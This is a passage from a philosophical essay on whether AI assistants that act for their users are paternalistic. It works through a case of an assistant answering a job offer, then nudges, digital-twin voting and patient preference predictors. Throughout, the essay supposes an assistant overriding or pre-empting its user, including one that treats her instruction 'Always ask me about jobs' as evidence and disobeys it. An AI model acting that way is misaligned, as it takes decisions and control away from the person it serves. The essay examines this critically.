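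For Quong, paternalism involves a negative judgment of the other person's ability to run her own life, which could concern her reasoning, willpower or control of her emotions. He doesn't require the paternalist to feel superior. A smoker who hides her husband's cigarettes may think he has too little willpower without thinking that she has any more. Cholbi replies that the smoker must at least believe she is better placed than her husband to get him what he wants.

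Both accounts clearly cover the two versions in which the assistant overrules Ana. Whether they cover the version in which it accepts without asking her depends on why it didn't ask. If it expected her to panic or put off the decision until the deadline had passed, it acted on a low opinion of her ability to decide. If it only wanted to save her the trouble, as a friend might who orders her usual coffee, Ana could still be furious, but Quong's definition doesn't apply because the assistant didn't act on such an opinion. Shiffrin's probably doesn't apply either, since the friend doesn't claim to be better at choosing coffee.

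It is also unclear whether software has opinions of anyone. Cholbi compares paternalism to cruelty, which people define by the attitude behind it even though someone can be cruel by accident. One could therefore look for the attitude in the people who built the assistant. A designer who has the assistant answer job offers because he thinks users handle them badly has made a negative judgment about Ana without meeting her, while a designer who does it to send fewer notifications has not. Two assistants could then send the same email on the same evidence, and only one would be paternalistic. That seems a poor way to decide whether Ana has a complaint.

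Consent changes whether the January version is paternalistic. Cholbi argues that when someone gives reasonably rational consent, her own judgment authorises the act, so nobody has replaced her judgment with their own. Some psychiatric patients sign Ulysses contracts, which are advance agreements to be treated during a later episode even if they resist. On his view, that treatment isn't paternalistic even when it is forced. An act she consented to might still be deceptive or manipulative, though.

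However, the agreement has to cover the act. In January Ana may have been thinking only of meeting requests and questions about invoices. If so, she never agreed to let the assistant decide where she lives, and it has accepted the job without her consent.

### Correcting means and correcting ends

Dworkin separates weak paternalism, which interferes with a person's chosen means when those means are likely to defeat the person's ends, from strong paternalism, which interferes with the ends themselves. If a man jumps from a window because he believes he will float to the ground, a weak paternalist may hold him back. If he jumps because he thinks it is important to be spontaneous, only a strong paternalist may stop him. *Future Imperfect*, on government paternalism, similarly distinguishes means-related from ends-related paternalism.

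Suppose Ana tells the assistant to accept because she thinks the job involves teaching, and the assistant has read the contract and knows that it doesn't. If it blocks her reply, it corrects her means. If she knows exactly what the job involves and wants the money, and the assistant blocks her because it thinks teaching matters more, it corrects her ends. People usually find the second harder to defend. (In the first case the assistant could also just tell her.)

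Cholbi explains the difference by separating three abilities: seeing an option as worth considering, choosing among the options, and carrying out the choice. He imagines a recovered alcoholic who wants her adult son not to drink. She could keep him from ever learning that alcohol is appealing, exaggerate its dangers, or, if he has already decided not to drink, hide an invitation to a bar. Cholbi thinks hiding the invitation is the least serious, because she shares her son's plan and doubts only that he will stick to it. By that standard, accepting the job for Ana without being asked is more serious than it first appears. Ana had no plan for the assistant to carry out, so it chose among the options for her, even if it chose as she would have.

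The version in which the assistant cites Ana's mother is harder to classify, because the assistant overrules what Ana wants tonight by appealing to something she has told it for years. Ben-Moshe, in *Internal and External Paternalism*, calls this kind of overruling internal paternalism, because the standard for judging the person mistaken comes from their own values. His example is a paralysed man who asks doctors to disconnect his ventilator, although he once told his wife that he would never prefer death. External paternalism uses someone else's values, such as society's.

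Ben-Moshe classes internal paternalism as a kind of strong paternalism because it treats the person's present ends as mistaken. But he notes that people defend weak paternalism in terms that fit internal paternalism just as well, since both claim to protect what the person "really" prefers. If a company advertises that its assistant "respects your values", it could therefore mean that the assistant takes Ana's present aims as given and helps her pursue them, or that it rejects them in favour of aims she used to state.

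Ana might reasonably ask why she should mind being overruled by her former self any less than by a stranger. Ben-Moshe answers that internal paternalism is easier to justify if reflection could lead her to accept the older value as authoritative. The intervention should therefore leave her able to reflect, and if she does so at length and still wants what she wants now, others should concede that she may really value it. Keeping a ventilator running gives the patient time to reconsider, but declining a job on the night of the deadline doesn't, because the offer is gone by morning. The defence therefore fits an assistant that reminds her, "You told me you'd never leave your mother's city," much better than one that declines the job for her.

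### A definition written for AI

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, define unjustified paternalism with AI systems in mind. They start from the capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which judges people's situations by what they are really able to do and be. They write Q for all the ways of living open to a person, and v for how well each one serves her considered goals. Because v gives a separate score for each goal, it doesn't have to reduce a life to one number. The best lives available to her are those that no alternative beats:

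M(Q, v) = all b in Q for which no b′ in Q has v(b′) ≻ v(b)

Here b and b′ are ways of living, and the symbol ≻ means at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. Suppose Ana has two goals, career and family, and scores each option out of ten. (London and Heidari use these two goals as an illustration too, and warn against taking such crude scores as a real description of a life.)

| Option | Career | Family | One of her best lives? |
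|---|---|---|---|
| The job in the other city | 9 | 4 | Yes |
| Her present job | 5 | 8 | Yes |
| A second offer, from a firm across town | 4 | 7 | No, her present job is better on both |

London and Heidari's condition for a permissible interaction is that, for each of Ana's best lives, she must still have an option that is at least as good on every goal. If the assistant declines the job at the firm across town, it meets the condition because she still has her present job. If it declines the job in the other city, it doesn't, because none of her remaining options scores at least 9 for career and 4 for family. This is true even if the assistant knows that Ana would have stayed where she is, because London and Heidari hold that choosing among her best lives is up to her.

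They allow that paternalism is sometimes justified, and adapt a case from the philosopher Alan Goldman. Two friends are talking on a subway platform. One of them wants the uptown train but, absorbed in the conversation, steps onto the downtown one, and the other grabs her hand and pulls her off. London and Heidari think this is justified because it meets four conditions:

- he knows what she would choose if she were well informed and had considered the matter;
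- she is unaware of a fact that would change her choice;
- he has no way to tell her in time; and
- the burden he puts on her is no greater than the risk of leaving her alone.

Paternalism that fails any of these conditions is unjustified. Ana has her phone beside her, so the assistant can tell her whatever it knows. The three versions in which it acts without her authorisation therefore all fail, and a more accurate model of her values wouldn't change that. If she were on a flight with no signal until after the deadline, and didn't know about the offer, accepting it without asking her might be justified. The assistant would still have to know what she would choose, and London and Heidari expect systems to misjudge people's values often. The weak results for digital twins on unfamiliar questions support that expectation.

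They treat authorisation differently from Cholbi. One of their examples is software a person installs before going out drinking, to stop herself sending messages she will regret. They call it justified paternalism, while on Cholbi's view her consent means it isn't paternalism at all. This disagreement is mostly about the word. Their reasons for approving of the software are more useful. She set it up herself to prevent something specific she expected to do, and it restricts her only briefly and slightly. Ana's January instruction has no end date and doesn't specify what it covers.

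### Where the definitions disagree

| What the assistant does | Dworkin | Shiffrin | Quong | London and Heidari |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines against her instruction, for her health | Paternalistic | Paternalistic | Paternalistic | Unjustified |
| Declines against her instruction, citing her earlier values | Paternalistic | Paternalistic | Paternalistic | Unjustified |
| Accepts unasked, as she would have | Paternalistic, if answering for her interferes with her autonomy | Only if it acts because it rates its judgment or agency above hers | Only if it acts on a low opinion of her ability to decide | Unjustified, because it could have asked |
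| Accepts under her January instruction | Not paternalistic, if she meant to include job offers | The same | Not paternalistic, if it acts only because she told it to | Easier to justify if she set narrow limits |

The definitions agree about the first two rows, so appealing to Ana's own values doesn't clear the assistant of the charge when it overrules her. They disagree about the unasked acceptance because their criteria differ. Dworkin asks what happened to Ana's control over the decision and whether she agreed. Shiffrin and Quong also ask what the other party thought of her. London and Heidari ask whether anyone could have given her the facts and let her choose.

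Dworkin suggests choosing a definition of paternalism to suit the problem at hand. For an AI assistant, there is a good case for combining his own three conditions with London and Heidari's test. A designer can find out whether a user agreed and whether the system could have contacted her, but would find it much harder to establish what judgment, if any, the software made about her.

### Steering people and letting them opt out

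An assistant can also influence Ana's decision without making it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler popularised the nudge, a way of presenting options that makes people more likely to pick one of them without removing the others or changing the incentives much. For example, a cafeteria can put the fruit at eye level and the cake on a lower shelf. Sunstein and Thaler want nudges to make people better off by their own judgment. They call this libertarian paternalism, but Dworkin doubts that "paternalism" fits, because many nudges don't interfere with anyone's liberty or autonomy, and he thinks "benevolence" would work as well.

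In his 2026 paper *Liberal AI*, Sunstein defends a personalised version that he calls a choice engine. According to *Brave New Nudge*, a critical essay on the paper from the Cosmos Institute, he starts from the argument that people should choose for themselves because they know their own situation best. An AI system might have better information than they do about what they don't know, how they are biased and what they will want next year. It could then steer each person towards what she would choose if adequately informed and free of bias, while leaving every option open.

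For Ana, a choice engine might put the offer at the top of her inbox with an acceptance already drafted. As long as nothing happens until she presses send, she can still refuse, so this is much closer to advice than to any of the four versions above.

The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object that the idea of what a person would choose without her biases assumes a rational agent inside her, with coherent preferences that errors prevent her from acting on. Suppose Ana leans towards the new job when the letter opens with the teaching, and towards staying when it opens with the distance from her mother, even though she reads every word both times and isn't tired or weak-willed. Removing her mistakes then wouldn't reveal which preference is really hers.

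The Cosmos Institute adds that somebody has to decide what counts as a bias. Ana's reluctance to move could be an irrational attachment to what she already has, or it could be loyalty. An engine that treats her reluctance as a bias will steer her towards the new job, and she may mistake the result for a discovery about herself. The engine will then learn from choices it has influenced, as Ana's assistant may already have done.

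In an earlier reply to Sugden, Sunstein argued that many people have clear preferences before anyone nudges them, as when a driver wants the quickest route, and that many others admit to a self-control problem and want help with it. He conceded that the test gives no single answer when people would be content with whichever option the nudge favoured. His argument is a good defence of navigation software and savings plans. It helps much less with Ana's job, since she could plausibly settle into either life and be glad of it afterwards.

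He and Thaler also argue that some influence is unavoidable, because options have to appear in some order. That is true, but the fact that Ana's inbox needs an order doesn't mean the order should come from a model of what she ought to want.

The Cosmos Institute objects mainly to what happens when the engine works. It reads John Stuart Mill as arguing that people develop judgment by choosing, much as they develop muscles by using them. Ana loses very little by accepting one recommendation about a car. But if she accepts recommendations on every important decision for ten years, she may lose the practice she needs to tell when to opt out, even though she still can. The essay cites a 2025 study by Bastani and colleagues, in which school students using ChatGPT scored 48 per cent higher on practice work and 17 per cent lower on later exams without it. This result makes the worry more plausible,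 but it concerns learning a school subject and doesn't establish that adults become worse at working out what they want.

According to the essay, Sunstein takes the risks of manipulation, self-interested designers and biased AI seriously, and calls for regulation. Those safeguards deal with engines that serve people badly, but they wouldn't restore the habit of choosing. Telling people they are being steered, which he also favours, wouldn't restore it either. Dworkin mentions a study of end-of-life care in which a default influenced people just as much after they had been told about it.

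Sunstein has a better reply in his earlier work on delegation, where he argues that making people choose can itself be paternalistic if they would rather not. Nobody has time to think hard about everything, and Ana might hand over her insurance and phone contract so she can spend the evening thinking about the job. But that argument holds only if she decided what to hand over.

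## Whether a perfect prediction would make asking unnecessary

Today's digital twins get people wrong often enough that an assistant has good reason to ask before it answers a job offer. Suppose that reason disappeared, and Ana's assistant never made a mistake about what she would choose. It predicts that she would accept the job, and if it asked her, she would accept. The argument for accepting without asking goes like this:

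1. The whole point of letting people decide for themselves is that the outcomes then fit their values.
2. The model finds the outcome that fits Ana's values at least as reliably as she does.
3. Asking her has a cost.
4. So acting without asking is at least as good as asking her.

Asking interrupts her evening, so the premise that it burdens her is easy to grant. The argument depends very little on that premise. If the first two premises are true, acting without asking would be just as good as asking, even if asking were no burden at all.

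### What the model is perfect at

The model predicts what Ana would choose, so it copies her mistakes and can't choose better than she would. If she would accept because she misread the contract, the correct prediction is that she accepts.

Ana's answer may also change during the evening, just as it might change with the opening of the company's letter. A perfect model predicts each answer correctly, but the assistant still has to pick one, and the predictions don't determine which. So the second premise holds only when her answer is fairly stable.

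Even if a machine can predict Ana perfectly, there is good reason to think she is still choosing, so the prediction alone doesn't make it pointless to ask her. In *Responsibility and the Value of Choice* (2013), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon thinks that choosing can be valuable even if heredity and environment cause our preferences, as long as our choices connect in the right way with what we prefer and value. For example, Ana's sister can predict that Ana won't sell their mother's ring, but Ana still makes the choice to keep it.

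### Three reasons to want a choice

The first premise is much weaker, because people want to choose for several reasons. In his earlier lectures, *The Significance of Choice* (1988), Scanlon begins with ordering in a restaurant. He wants a meal he will like, and picking from the menu is usually the best way to get one. This reason is instrumental, so it depends on whether he has a better way to get a good meal. If the food is unfamiliar, he may do better by letting a friend who knows it well order for him. A perfect model would always order the right meal, so it would remove this reason for choosing.

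Another reason Scanlon gives is representational (he calls it "demonstrative" in the lectures). People want some outcomes to express their own taste, judgment or feelings. Scanlon wants to choose the pictures on his walls and write his own lectures, even though an art expert or a talented graduate student might do better. He feels this more strongly about his career, where he works and how he lives.

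The last reason is symbolic. Where people expect competent adults to make a certain kind of choice, a person who is denied that choice seems less than competent. Teenagers may feel humiliated if their mothers insist on choosing their clothes, presumably even if the clothes are exactly what they would have bought.

Scanlon also wants to choose his wife's anniversary present himself, though he admits that she would be better at picking something she likes. If a perfect assistant bought the unusual present he would have found after three weekends of looking, his wife would unwrap the same object, but it would no longer show that he had remembered the date or spent those weekends thinking about what would amuse her. She would probably be disappointed to learn how he got it. The assistant could have reminded him of the date without spoiling anything.

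Perfect prediction can weaken these other two reasons without removing them. If a model furnished Ana's flat exactly as she would have, the flat would still reflect her taste but not any decision she made, and some people care only about the taste. The symbolic reason depends on custom, so if everyone's assistant answered job offers, nobody would think less of Ana for letting hers do so.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people value choosing even when a machine chooses better. *Give Me a Choice* (2024) tested AI support that restricted people's options to different degrees. Taking the choice away made their decisions more accurate, because the AI's advice was very good. But having a choice made people feel more autonomous and find the task more meaningful, and both effects grew over time. The experiment scored decisions for accuracy, so it is weaker evidence about choices like Ana's,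 where the right answer depends on what she values.

People also differ in how they respond to being predicted. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), participants imagined that an AI had predicted their behaviour and that a reward depended on the prediction. Some happily did what the AI had predicted in order to get the reward, but one wanted to know that if they missed an interview, it was because of their own decision and not the AI's.

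### Letting a twin vote

Voting raises a further problem. Suppose Ana's digital twin votes in a referendum exactly as she would have. Several people have proposed something like this. César Hidalgo's *Augmented Democracy* would use digital twins to let people take part directly in many democratic decisions. Schneier on Security's *AI and Lossy Bottlenecks* (2023) argues that a ballot reduces a voter's many views to a few options, and that an AI could convey those views in detail and argue for specific policies on the voter's behalf. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* predicts that such systems will influence lobbying and possibly voting, perhaps starting outside government. It mentions a proposal for AI proxies to vote on behalf of investment funds that control shareholder votes.

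The best argument for these proposals is that most people currently have no direct say on most laws. Ana doesn't have time to study two hundred bills a year, so on most of them her twin would cast a vote where she would otherwise have cast none.

That argument doesn't support replacing a vote she would have cast. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) considers a similar proposal, that an AI with a perfect understanding of human values should choose which questions scientists study. The paper accepts that such an AI might serve the public better than scientists and funders do now, and it supports letting AI propose research agendas. But it argues that even if an AI could predict an election with certainty, its prediction couldn't replace the election, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* also treats "Automated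 Plebiscites" as a dystopia and favors using AI to improve deliberation.

Perfect predictions also don't determine whose votes to count. Suppose each of a town's 100 voters has an AI twin that correctly predicts their vote on a new road. In an election, 60 of them would turn out, and the road would win by 35 to 25. Of the 40 who would stay at home, 10 favour the road and 30 oppose it, so if every twin votes, the road loses by 55 to 45. Counting the people who would have stayed at home may be fairer, but the town would have to decide that for itself.

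SWI swissinfo.ch describes a proposal for "Digital Twin Citizens", which would learn people's political views and vote in a first, non-binding round. After a public debate about the results, citizens would cast the real votes themselves and could change their twin's choice. This is much closer to advice than to a twin that votes in Ana's place. But people tend to stick with defaults, so a voter who sees her twin's choice already filled in may leave it there without much thought.

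### Her answer as evidence, and as an instruction

In a vote, what people say settles the matter, whether or not they are good judges of what suits them. Daniel Groll's *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* (2012) applies a similar idea to decisions about one person's good. Bob, a competent patient, needs a feeding tube and refuses the surgery. Two doctors might both respect his refusal, but for different reasons. One stops because Bob has said no. In Groll's terms, she treats his will as structurally decisive, meaning that it excludes the question of what would be good for him. The other treats his will as substantially decisive, meaning that she weighs it alongside his health and his chances and finds that it tips the balance.

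The second doctor tells Bob she has decided against surgery because he doesn't want it. Bob is annoyed and says that it wasn't her decision. Groll thinks Bob is right. She did what he wanted, and did it because he wanted it, but she still failed to respect his will. (Weighing a wish in this way can be appropriate when a patient isn't competent to decide.)

Groll contrasts instructions with factual claims. If an engineer tells you that a bridge is safe, her word matters only as evidence, and you have no reason to believe it if you know the bridge is unsafe. But you can sensibly tell someone, "I know no good will come of this, but you told me to do it, so I will." A person's instruction about her own affairs can be a reason to act even when it is poor evidence of what is good for her.

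The argument for not asking treats Ana's answer like the engineer's. If her answer is only evidence about what suits her, the assistant can use equally good evidence instead. But if it is an instruction, a prediction can't replace it, because she hasn't given the instruction yet.

Another of Groll's cases closely resembles the job offer. Sabina secretly pays off the debts of her friend Ernest, who has never thought about whether he would want this. She can't be following his will, because he doesn't have one on the subject. Ana doesn't have one about the job offer either if she hasn't seen it. The assistant has far more information about Ana than Sabina needs about Ernest, but it is still correctly predicting a decision that Ana hasn't made.

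One might object that this would make every surprise present disrespectful. Groll replies that people who give presents normally rely on tacit permission, which the other person can withdraw. Someone who keeps buying a friend things she hates no longer has that permission. Ana has probably given her assistant tacit permission to reorder printer ink, but few people would say she has given it tacit permission to accept a job for her.

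*On the Normative Connection Between Paternalism and Rights* (Sheintul 2022) describes Groll as holding that paternalism towards a competent adult always violates a right, and is always wrong to that extent. If so, a better model would make a bad outcome for Ana less likely, but it would not reduce the threat to her right to decide.

### The consent she would have given

A defender of the assistant could concede that Ana never gave an instruction but argue that she would have consented. The best-known objection comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not the Gerald Dworkin who defined paternalism). John Rawls had defended his principles of justice by arguing that people would agree to them under fair conditions. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, not even a weak one. David Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, compares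 this to being thirsty, when it doesn't help that there would have been water here in other circumstances.

Hypothetical consent may also seem to add nothing to the justification for a decision. An unconscious patient would agree to a blood transfusion because she wants to live, so her wish to live seems to justify the transfusion without the consent she would have given. Similarly, if Ana would take the job because she loves teaching, an assistant could simply cite her love of teaching as the reason to take it.

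Enoch answers that the patient's particular reason for agreeing often doesn't matter. She might agree because she fears death, because her family needs her, or because she wants to finish a philosophy paper. If the transfusion is permissible in all of these cases, the best explanation may be that she would agree, since that is what the cases have in common. He compares this with chemistry, where a substance's solubility can explain an effect whichever physical structure makes it soluble.

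Enoch then says that whether hypothetical consent can stand in for actual consent depends on why actual consent matters in the particular case. He describes two unconscious patients who would both refuse a transfusion if they were awake. One is a Christian Scientist who sees her faith as part of who she is. The other is terrified of needles and wishes he weren't. Enoch thinks that a doctor may treat the second patient, and that treating the first is at least more troubling because it goes against something central to her. Since both would have refused, the difference must lie in how central the refusal is to each patient. Enoch calls the value at stake non-alienation, which means living by one's own deep commitments.

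In Enoch's other, more ordinary example, his daughter won't pass him the salt because she is worried about his health. He says he understands the risk and wants the salt anyway, and she still refuses. None of his deep commitments involves salt, but it is his dinner, and he should have the final say. Enoch's term for this value is sovereignty.

Enoch argues that hypothetical consent can protect non-alienation but not sovereignty. A doctor who follows an unconscious patient's deepest commitments keeps the patient's life in line with them. But if a decision is a person's to make, it is irrelevant that they would have made it differently in other conditions. Similarly, a government might rule exactly as everyone's deepest commitments require and still be a dictatorship, because the people it governs have no say.

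If the assistant accepts the job because teaching matters so much to Ana, her life will fit her commitments, but she won't have had the final say. The salt case is only a partial match, because Enoch had already insisted on having the salt and Ana hasn't insisted on anything. The defender can therefore say that the assistant hasn't overruled her, but this is true only because it answered before she could say anything. She was awake at home that evening, so unlike the unconscious patients, she could have exercised her sovereignty.

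In *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy* (2024), Enoch adds that full autonomy requires the right link between the two values. He borrows an example from the theory of knowledge, in which a skilled archer may hit the bullseye by luck rather than because of her skill. Suppose, similarly, that Enoch keeps kosher and finds bacon hard to resist. A cafeteria owner who knows this puts the bacon below eye level, and Enoch doesn't take any. He could have taken it, and he stayed true to his commitment, but a good explanation of why he did so has to mention the owner. To be fully autonomous, he would have to live by his commitments because he was in control.

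Ana could fall short in the same way even if she makes the choice. Suppose she sends an acceptance drafted by a choice engine, mainly because it is there. The outcome fits her values, but largely because of the engine. Enoch treats autonomy as a matter of degree, so the loss may be small. It is much greater if the assistant sends the acceptance itself. With a perfect model, the outcome doesn't fit her values by luck, but it fits through the assistant's skill rather than Ana's.

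Not everyone agrees that there is a loss. Enoch notes that another philosopher, Valdman, denies that anything like sovereignty is valuable. If Valdman is right, the first premise looks much stronger, because the only remaining question is whether Ana's life fits her commitments, and the model can ensure that it does. Enoch replies by appealing to intuition. He challenges anyone who agrees with Valdman to watch a clip from the television comedy *Curb Your Enthusiasm* and deny that the hostess in it loses any autonomy. The salt case also relies on intuition, and it is hard to see what other kind of evidence could settle the matter.

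### If she wants to be asked, the model will know

The most natural defence is that a perfect model would include all of this. If Ana values deciding for herself, the model will include that, and the assistant will ask her. On this view, the objections so far apply only to incomplete models.

This reply works for some cases. In an example Enoch borrows from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil, a colleague who is away from his office would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but would resent it if you took the book without asking. An assistant would take the book if it predicted only his answer, but would ask first if it also predicted his resentment. For the same reason, an assistant with a good enough model of Scanlon would leave him to choose the anniversary present.

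The case for asking is weaker when people don't mind not being asked. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) imagines people so tired of making decisions that they become "happy slaves" to an AI that chooses their dinner, partner, job and vote. A perfect model of these people would correctly predict that they don't want to be asked. The paper argues that their lives would lose any coherent meaning, but that is speculation, and some of them might be content. If so, perhaps the assistant does them no wrong by choosing their dinner without asking. Voting is different because other citizens have to live under the result, and one person's indifference can't settle whether that result has authority over them.

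The reply also fails when other things outweigh the wish to decide. Say the model assigns a value of 30 to Ana getting the job and 10 to her making the decision herself. It correctly predicts that she would eventually choose to accept, but that if asked tonight, she would hesitate past the deadline and lose the offer. Asking is therefore worth 10 and not asking is worth 30, so the assistant accepts for her. She might be grateful the next day, but she might also say that losing the job by hesitating was her mistake to make.

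Changing the numbers doesn't remove the problem. If deciding for herself were worth 40 to Ana, the assistant would ask, but it would be acting like the doctor who weighed Bob's refusal and found it decisive. Suppose Ana says, "Always ask me about jobs." The assistant treats this as new evidence and correctly raises its estimate of what deciding is worth to her from 10 to 25. That is still less than 30, so it disobeys her and accepts the next offer without asking.

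The assistant's designers could prevent this by making Ana's instruction a rule that no score can outweigh. That would make the assistant better, but it would then ask Ana because she told it to, whether or not asking produced the outcome that best fitted her values, so the designers would have given up the first premise.

### Choices that people are glad to hand over

Defenders have a better answer when they point out that people already let others decide a great deal for them. Diners let a friend order, and patients often take whatever their doctor recommends. Sometimes people would rather not choose at all. Scanlon would prefer not to decide whether a friend or a stranger gets a job, because he doesn't want the result to reflect how he weighed merit against loyalty. His most extreme example is Sophie, the mother in William Styron's novel whom a camp guard forces to choose which of her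 children will live. He says it would have been better for her if the guard had chosen.

People who do hand over a task may care less about how the other party thinks. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) studied whether people want an AI adviser to share their reasons as well as reach the same decisions. Participants' relative preference for shared reasons weakened when they considered situations that gave the adviser more autonomy. The paper notes that the parts of the study also differed in other ways, so autonomy may not fully explain the change. Still, the finding fits the defenders' view that someone who delegates mostly wants a good result.

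Asking is also a burden, as Sunstein argues in his case for delegation. If the assistant checked with Ana about every invoice and brand of washing powder, she might approve the job offer without reading it. She also loses very little if the assistant picks the washing powder. Scanlon similarly finds the loss of freedom trivial in the case of seat belts, though some people resent even a warning buzzer as an intrusion.

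These are good reasons for an assistant to act unasked in small matters, but they are not enough to support the general argument, because in most of the examples, as in Sunstein's, the person decided to delegate. The seat belt example also shows that people disagree about what is trivial, and Enoch cared about the salt. A perfect model would predict which things Ana considers trivial, and could be a very good guide to what she would like to delegate, but the decision to delegate would still be hers.

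Defenders can also draw on Scanlon, who thinks an outcome is often legitimate because a person had a choice, whether or not she made one. In his example, his gym is closing and notifies him that it will give away anything left in the lockers after April 1. He means to collect his shoes and racquet but forgets. The gym may give them away even though he never decided to part with them, because he had a fair chance to prevent it. By the same reasoning, an assistant that tells Ana it will reorder her washing powder on Friday has probably done enough, even if she never replies.

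An assistant would be much harder to defend if it told Ana it would accept the job at midnight unless she objected. Scanlon allows that when the stakes are high, as in marriage, only explicit and deliberate consent may protect people well enough. The stakes of Ana's move to another city are closer to those of marriage than to those of a decision about old gym shoes.

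## Deciding for patients who can no longer decide

Ana's assistant could have asked her about the job. Suppose that many years later a severe stroke leaves her unconscious and on a ventilator. Her doctors think she could survive for years but will probably never speak or live alone again. They want to know whether to keep the ventilator running. Nobody can ask Ana, so the strongest objection to acting on a prediction no longer applies.

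Ana never wrote an advance directive, a document stating which treatments she would want if she couldn't speak for herself. Most people don't, according to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, and a directive often fails to cover the situation its writer ends up in. With no directive from Ana, the decision falls to her sister.

### Two standards for whoever decides

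Substituted judgment requires Ana's sister to choose as Ana would have chosen, while the best-interests standard requires her to choose what is best for Ana. If the doctors expect Ana to be comfortable, recognise her family and enjoy music, keeping her alive may be best for her. But Ana used to tell friends that she would rather die than have other people wash and feed her. Her sister would probably ask the doctors to stop life-sustaining treatment under substituted judgment, and might ask them to continue it under the best-interests standard.

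Countries differ in how much weight they give to a patient's wishes and to her best interests. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) explains that doctors in Singapore who are deciding whether to resuscitate a patient must consider her best interests, but don't have to follow her recorded wishes or the instructions of the person she appointed.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, give the usual case for substituted judgment. It respects the autonomy the patient used to have, and it is hard to do without because doctors often can't say which treatment is best until they know how she would weigh length of life against quality of life. In Enoch's terms, substituted judgment can keep her life in line with her deep commitments, but it can't give her the final say.

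The standards overlap, since what is good for Ana depends partly on what she cares about. In *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026) therefore propose using AI predictions in best-interests decisions too. A predicted refusal could then count as one consideration, alongside her comfort and her chances of recovery.

### How well relatives predict

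Substituted judgment only works if somebody knows what the patient would have chosen. In 2006 Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler reviewed the evidence on surrogates, the relatives and others who decide for patients, and found that surrogates predicted patients' choices correctly 68 per cent of the time.

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains where that figure comes from. In 16 studies, researchers asked people to imagine they had lost the ability to decide for themselves, and to say whether they would want treatments such as a ventilator or cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). Their surrogates separately predicted their answers. The studies covered 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and over 90 per cent of the scenarios involved treatment the patient needed to stay alive. In one scenario, which closely resembles Ana's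 case, a major stroke has left the patient in a coma, unable to breathe without a machine.

*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reviewed studies of scenarios with cognitive impairment and found a median accuracy of 71 per cent. Accuracy can differ greatly between scenarios. In a 1997 study of 60 pairs, it ranged from 17 per cent in one to 97 per cent in another. If those questions had yes-or-no answers, random guesses would have been right about half the time, so relatives in the lowest-scoring scenario must have shared a mistaken idea of what patients wanted.

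Some writers on AI rate relatives much lower. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* calls them no more reliable than chance, and *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences* puts typical caregivers at 50 per cent. These figures are hard to reconcile with the reviews, and they make any predictor look better than it should. A predictor that scores 70 per cent is well above chance but only matches the average relative.

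A simple conversation about the patient's values can also make relatives' predictions more accurate. In the 1997 study, surrogates who had listened to the patient discuss her values with a member of the research team predicted more accurately than those who hadn't. A 1994 study of 50 pairs also found higher accuracy when the two had already talked about the patient's preferences. An algorithm should therefore be compared with relatives who have had such a conversation, as well as with those who haven't.

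### From group statistics to the patient's own data

David Wendler, who worked on the 2006 review, later joined Annette Rid in proposing that statistics could do better. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes their 2014 Patient Preference Predictor, which later writers call the PPP or P3. Researchers would ask many people which treatments they would want in various situations, and record their age, gender, education, religion, health and attitudes. They would then use a statistical model to find which characteristics go with which choices. When a patient could no longer decide, the hospital would enter her characteristics and get the probability that she would want each treatment.

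If 70 per cent of women with Ana's characteristics would refuse long-term ventilation, the P3 would give a 70 per cent chance that Ana would refuse. Its predictions might well be right more often than her sister's, and using it would spare her sister some of the strain of guessing.

Critics replied that such a prediction would fail to respect Ana even if it were correct. She might refuse because she watched her father die slowly and made up her mind then. Another woman might share her age, education and religion but not that history, and the P3 would give both women the same figure. The critics wanted a prediction based on the patient's own values and reasons.

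Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, responded with the Personalised Patient Preference Predictor, or P4, in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024). They proposed fine-tuning a language model on material by or about the individual patient, such as her emails, blog posts and medical records. The model would infer her values and predict what she would choose. They want it to inform surrogates and doctors, who would still make the decision. In *Patient preference predictors revisited*, Ferrario (2025) calls the succession of increasingly personal predictors a "race for Px".

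Whether a P4 avoids the complaint depends on where each answer comes from. A model fine-tuned on Ana's emails retains what it learned from other people's writing. If her emails discuss her father's death and what she concluded from it, the prediction may reflect her reasons. If they are all about invoices and holidays, the prediction has to come from what people in general say about ventilators, as it would with a P3, even if the model writes like Ana.

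### What the medical experiments found

Earp and colleagues hadn't finished a full prototype of a P4 when they wrote their 2026 paper, so the evidence comes from systems that resemble it in different ways.

Starke and colleagues built the first working predictor based on machine learning, described in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (NEJM AI, 2025). They tried several learning methods on data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a long-running European survey of health and ageing. The highest average accuracy was 70.6 per cent, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. Earp and colleagues call this a "P4-like prototype" and point out that two of its developers, Starke and Jox, had earlier thought the P4 too optimistic.

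The result is weaker evidence about the P4 than it seems. The developers call their system a patient preference predictor, the name of Rid and Wendler's population-based tool, and they trained it on survey data rather than one patient's writings. The 70.6 per cent figure is also hard to judge without knowing how well a program would have done by giving everybody the most common answer.

An experiment with GPT-4, a model now several generations old, came closer to learning from one patient's choices. It used a standard method from health economics in which a person repeatedly chooses between two treatments that differ in, for example, benefits and side effects. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences* describes 50 synthetic patients, each with answers to 48 questions. The researchers derived these answers from real choices about cancer care. They gave GPT-4 some of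 a patient's answers, and it predicted others.

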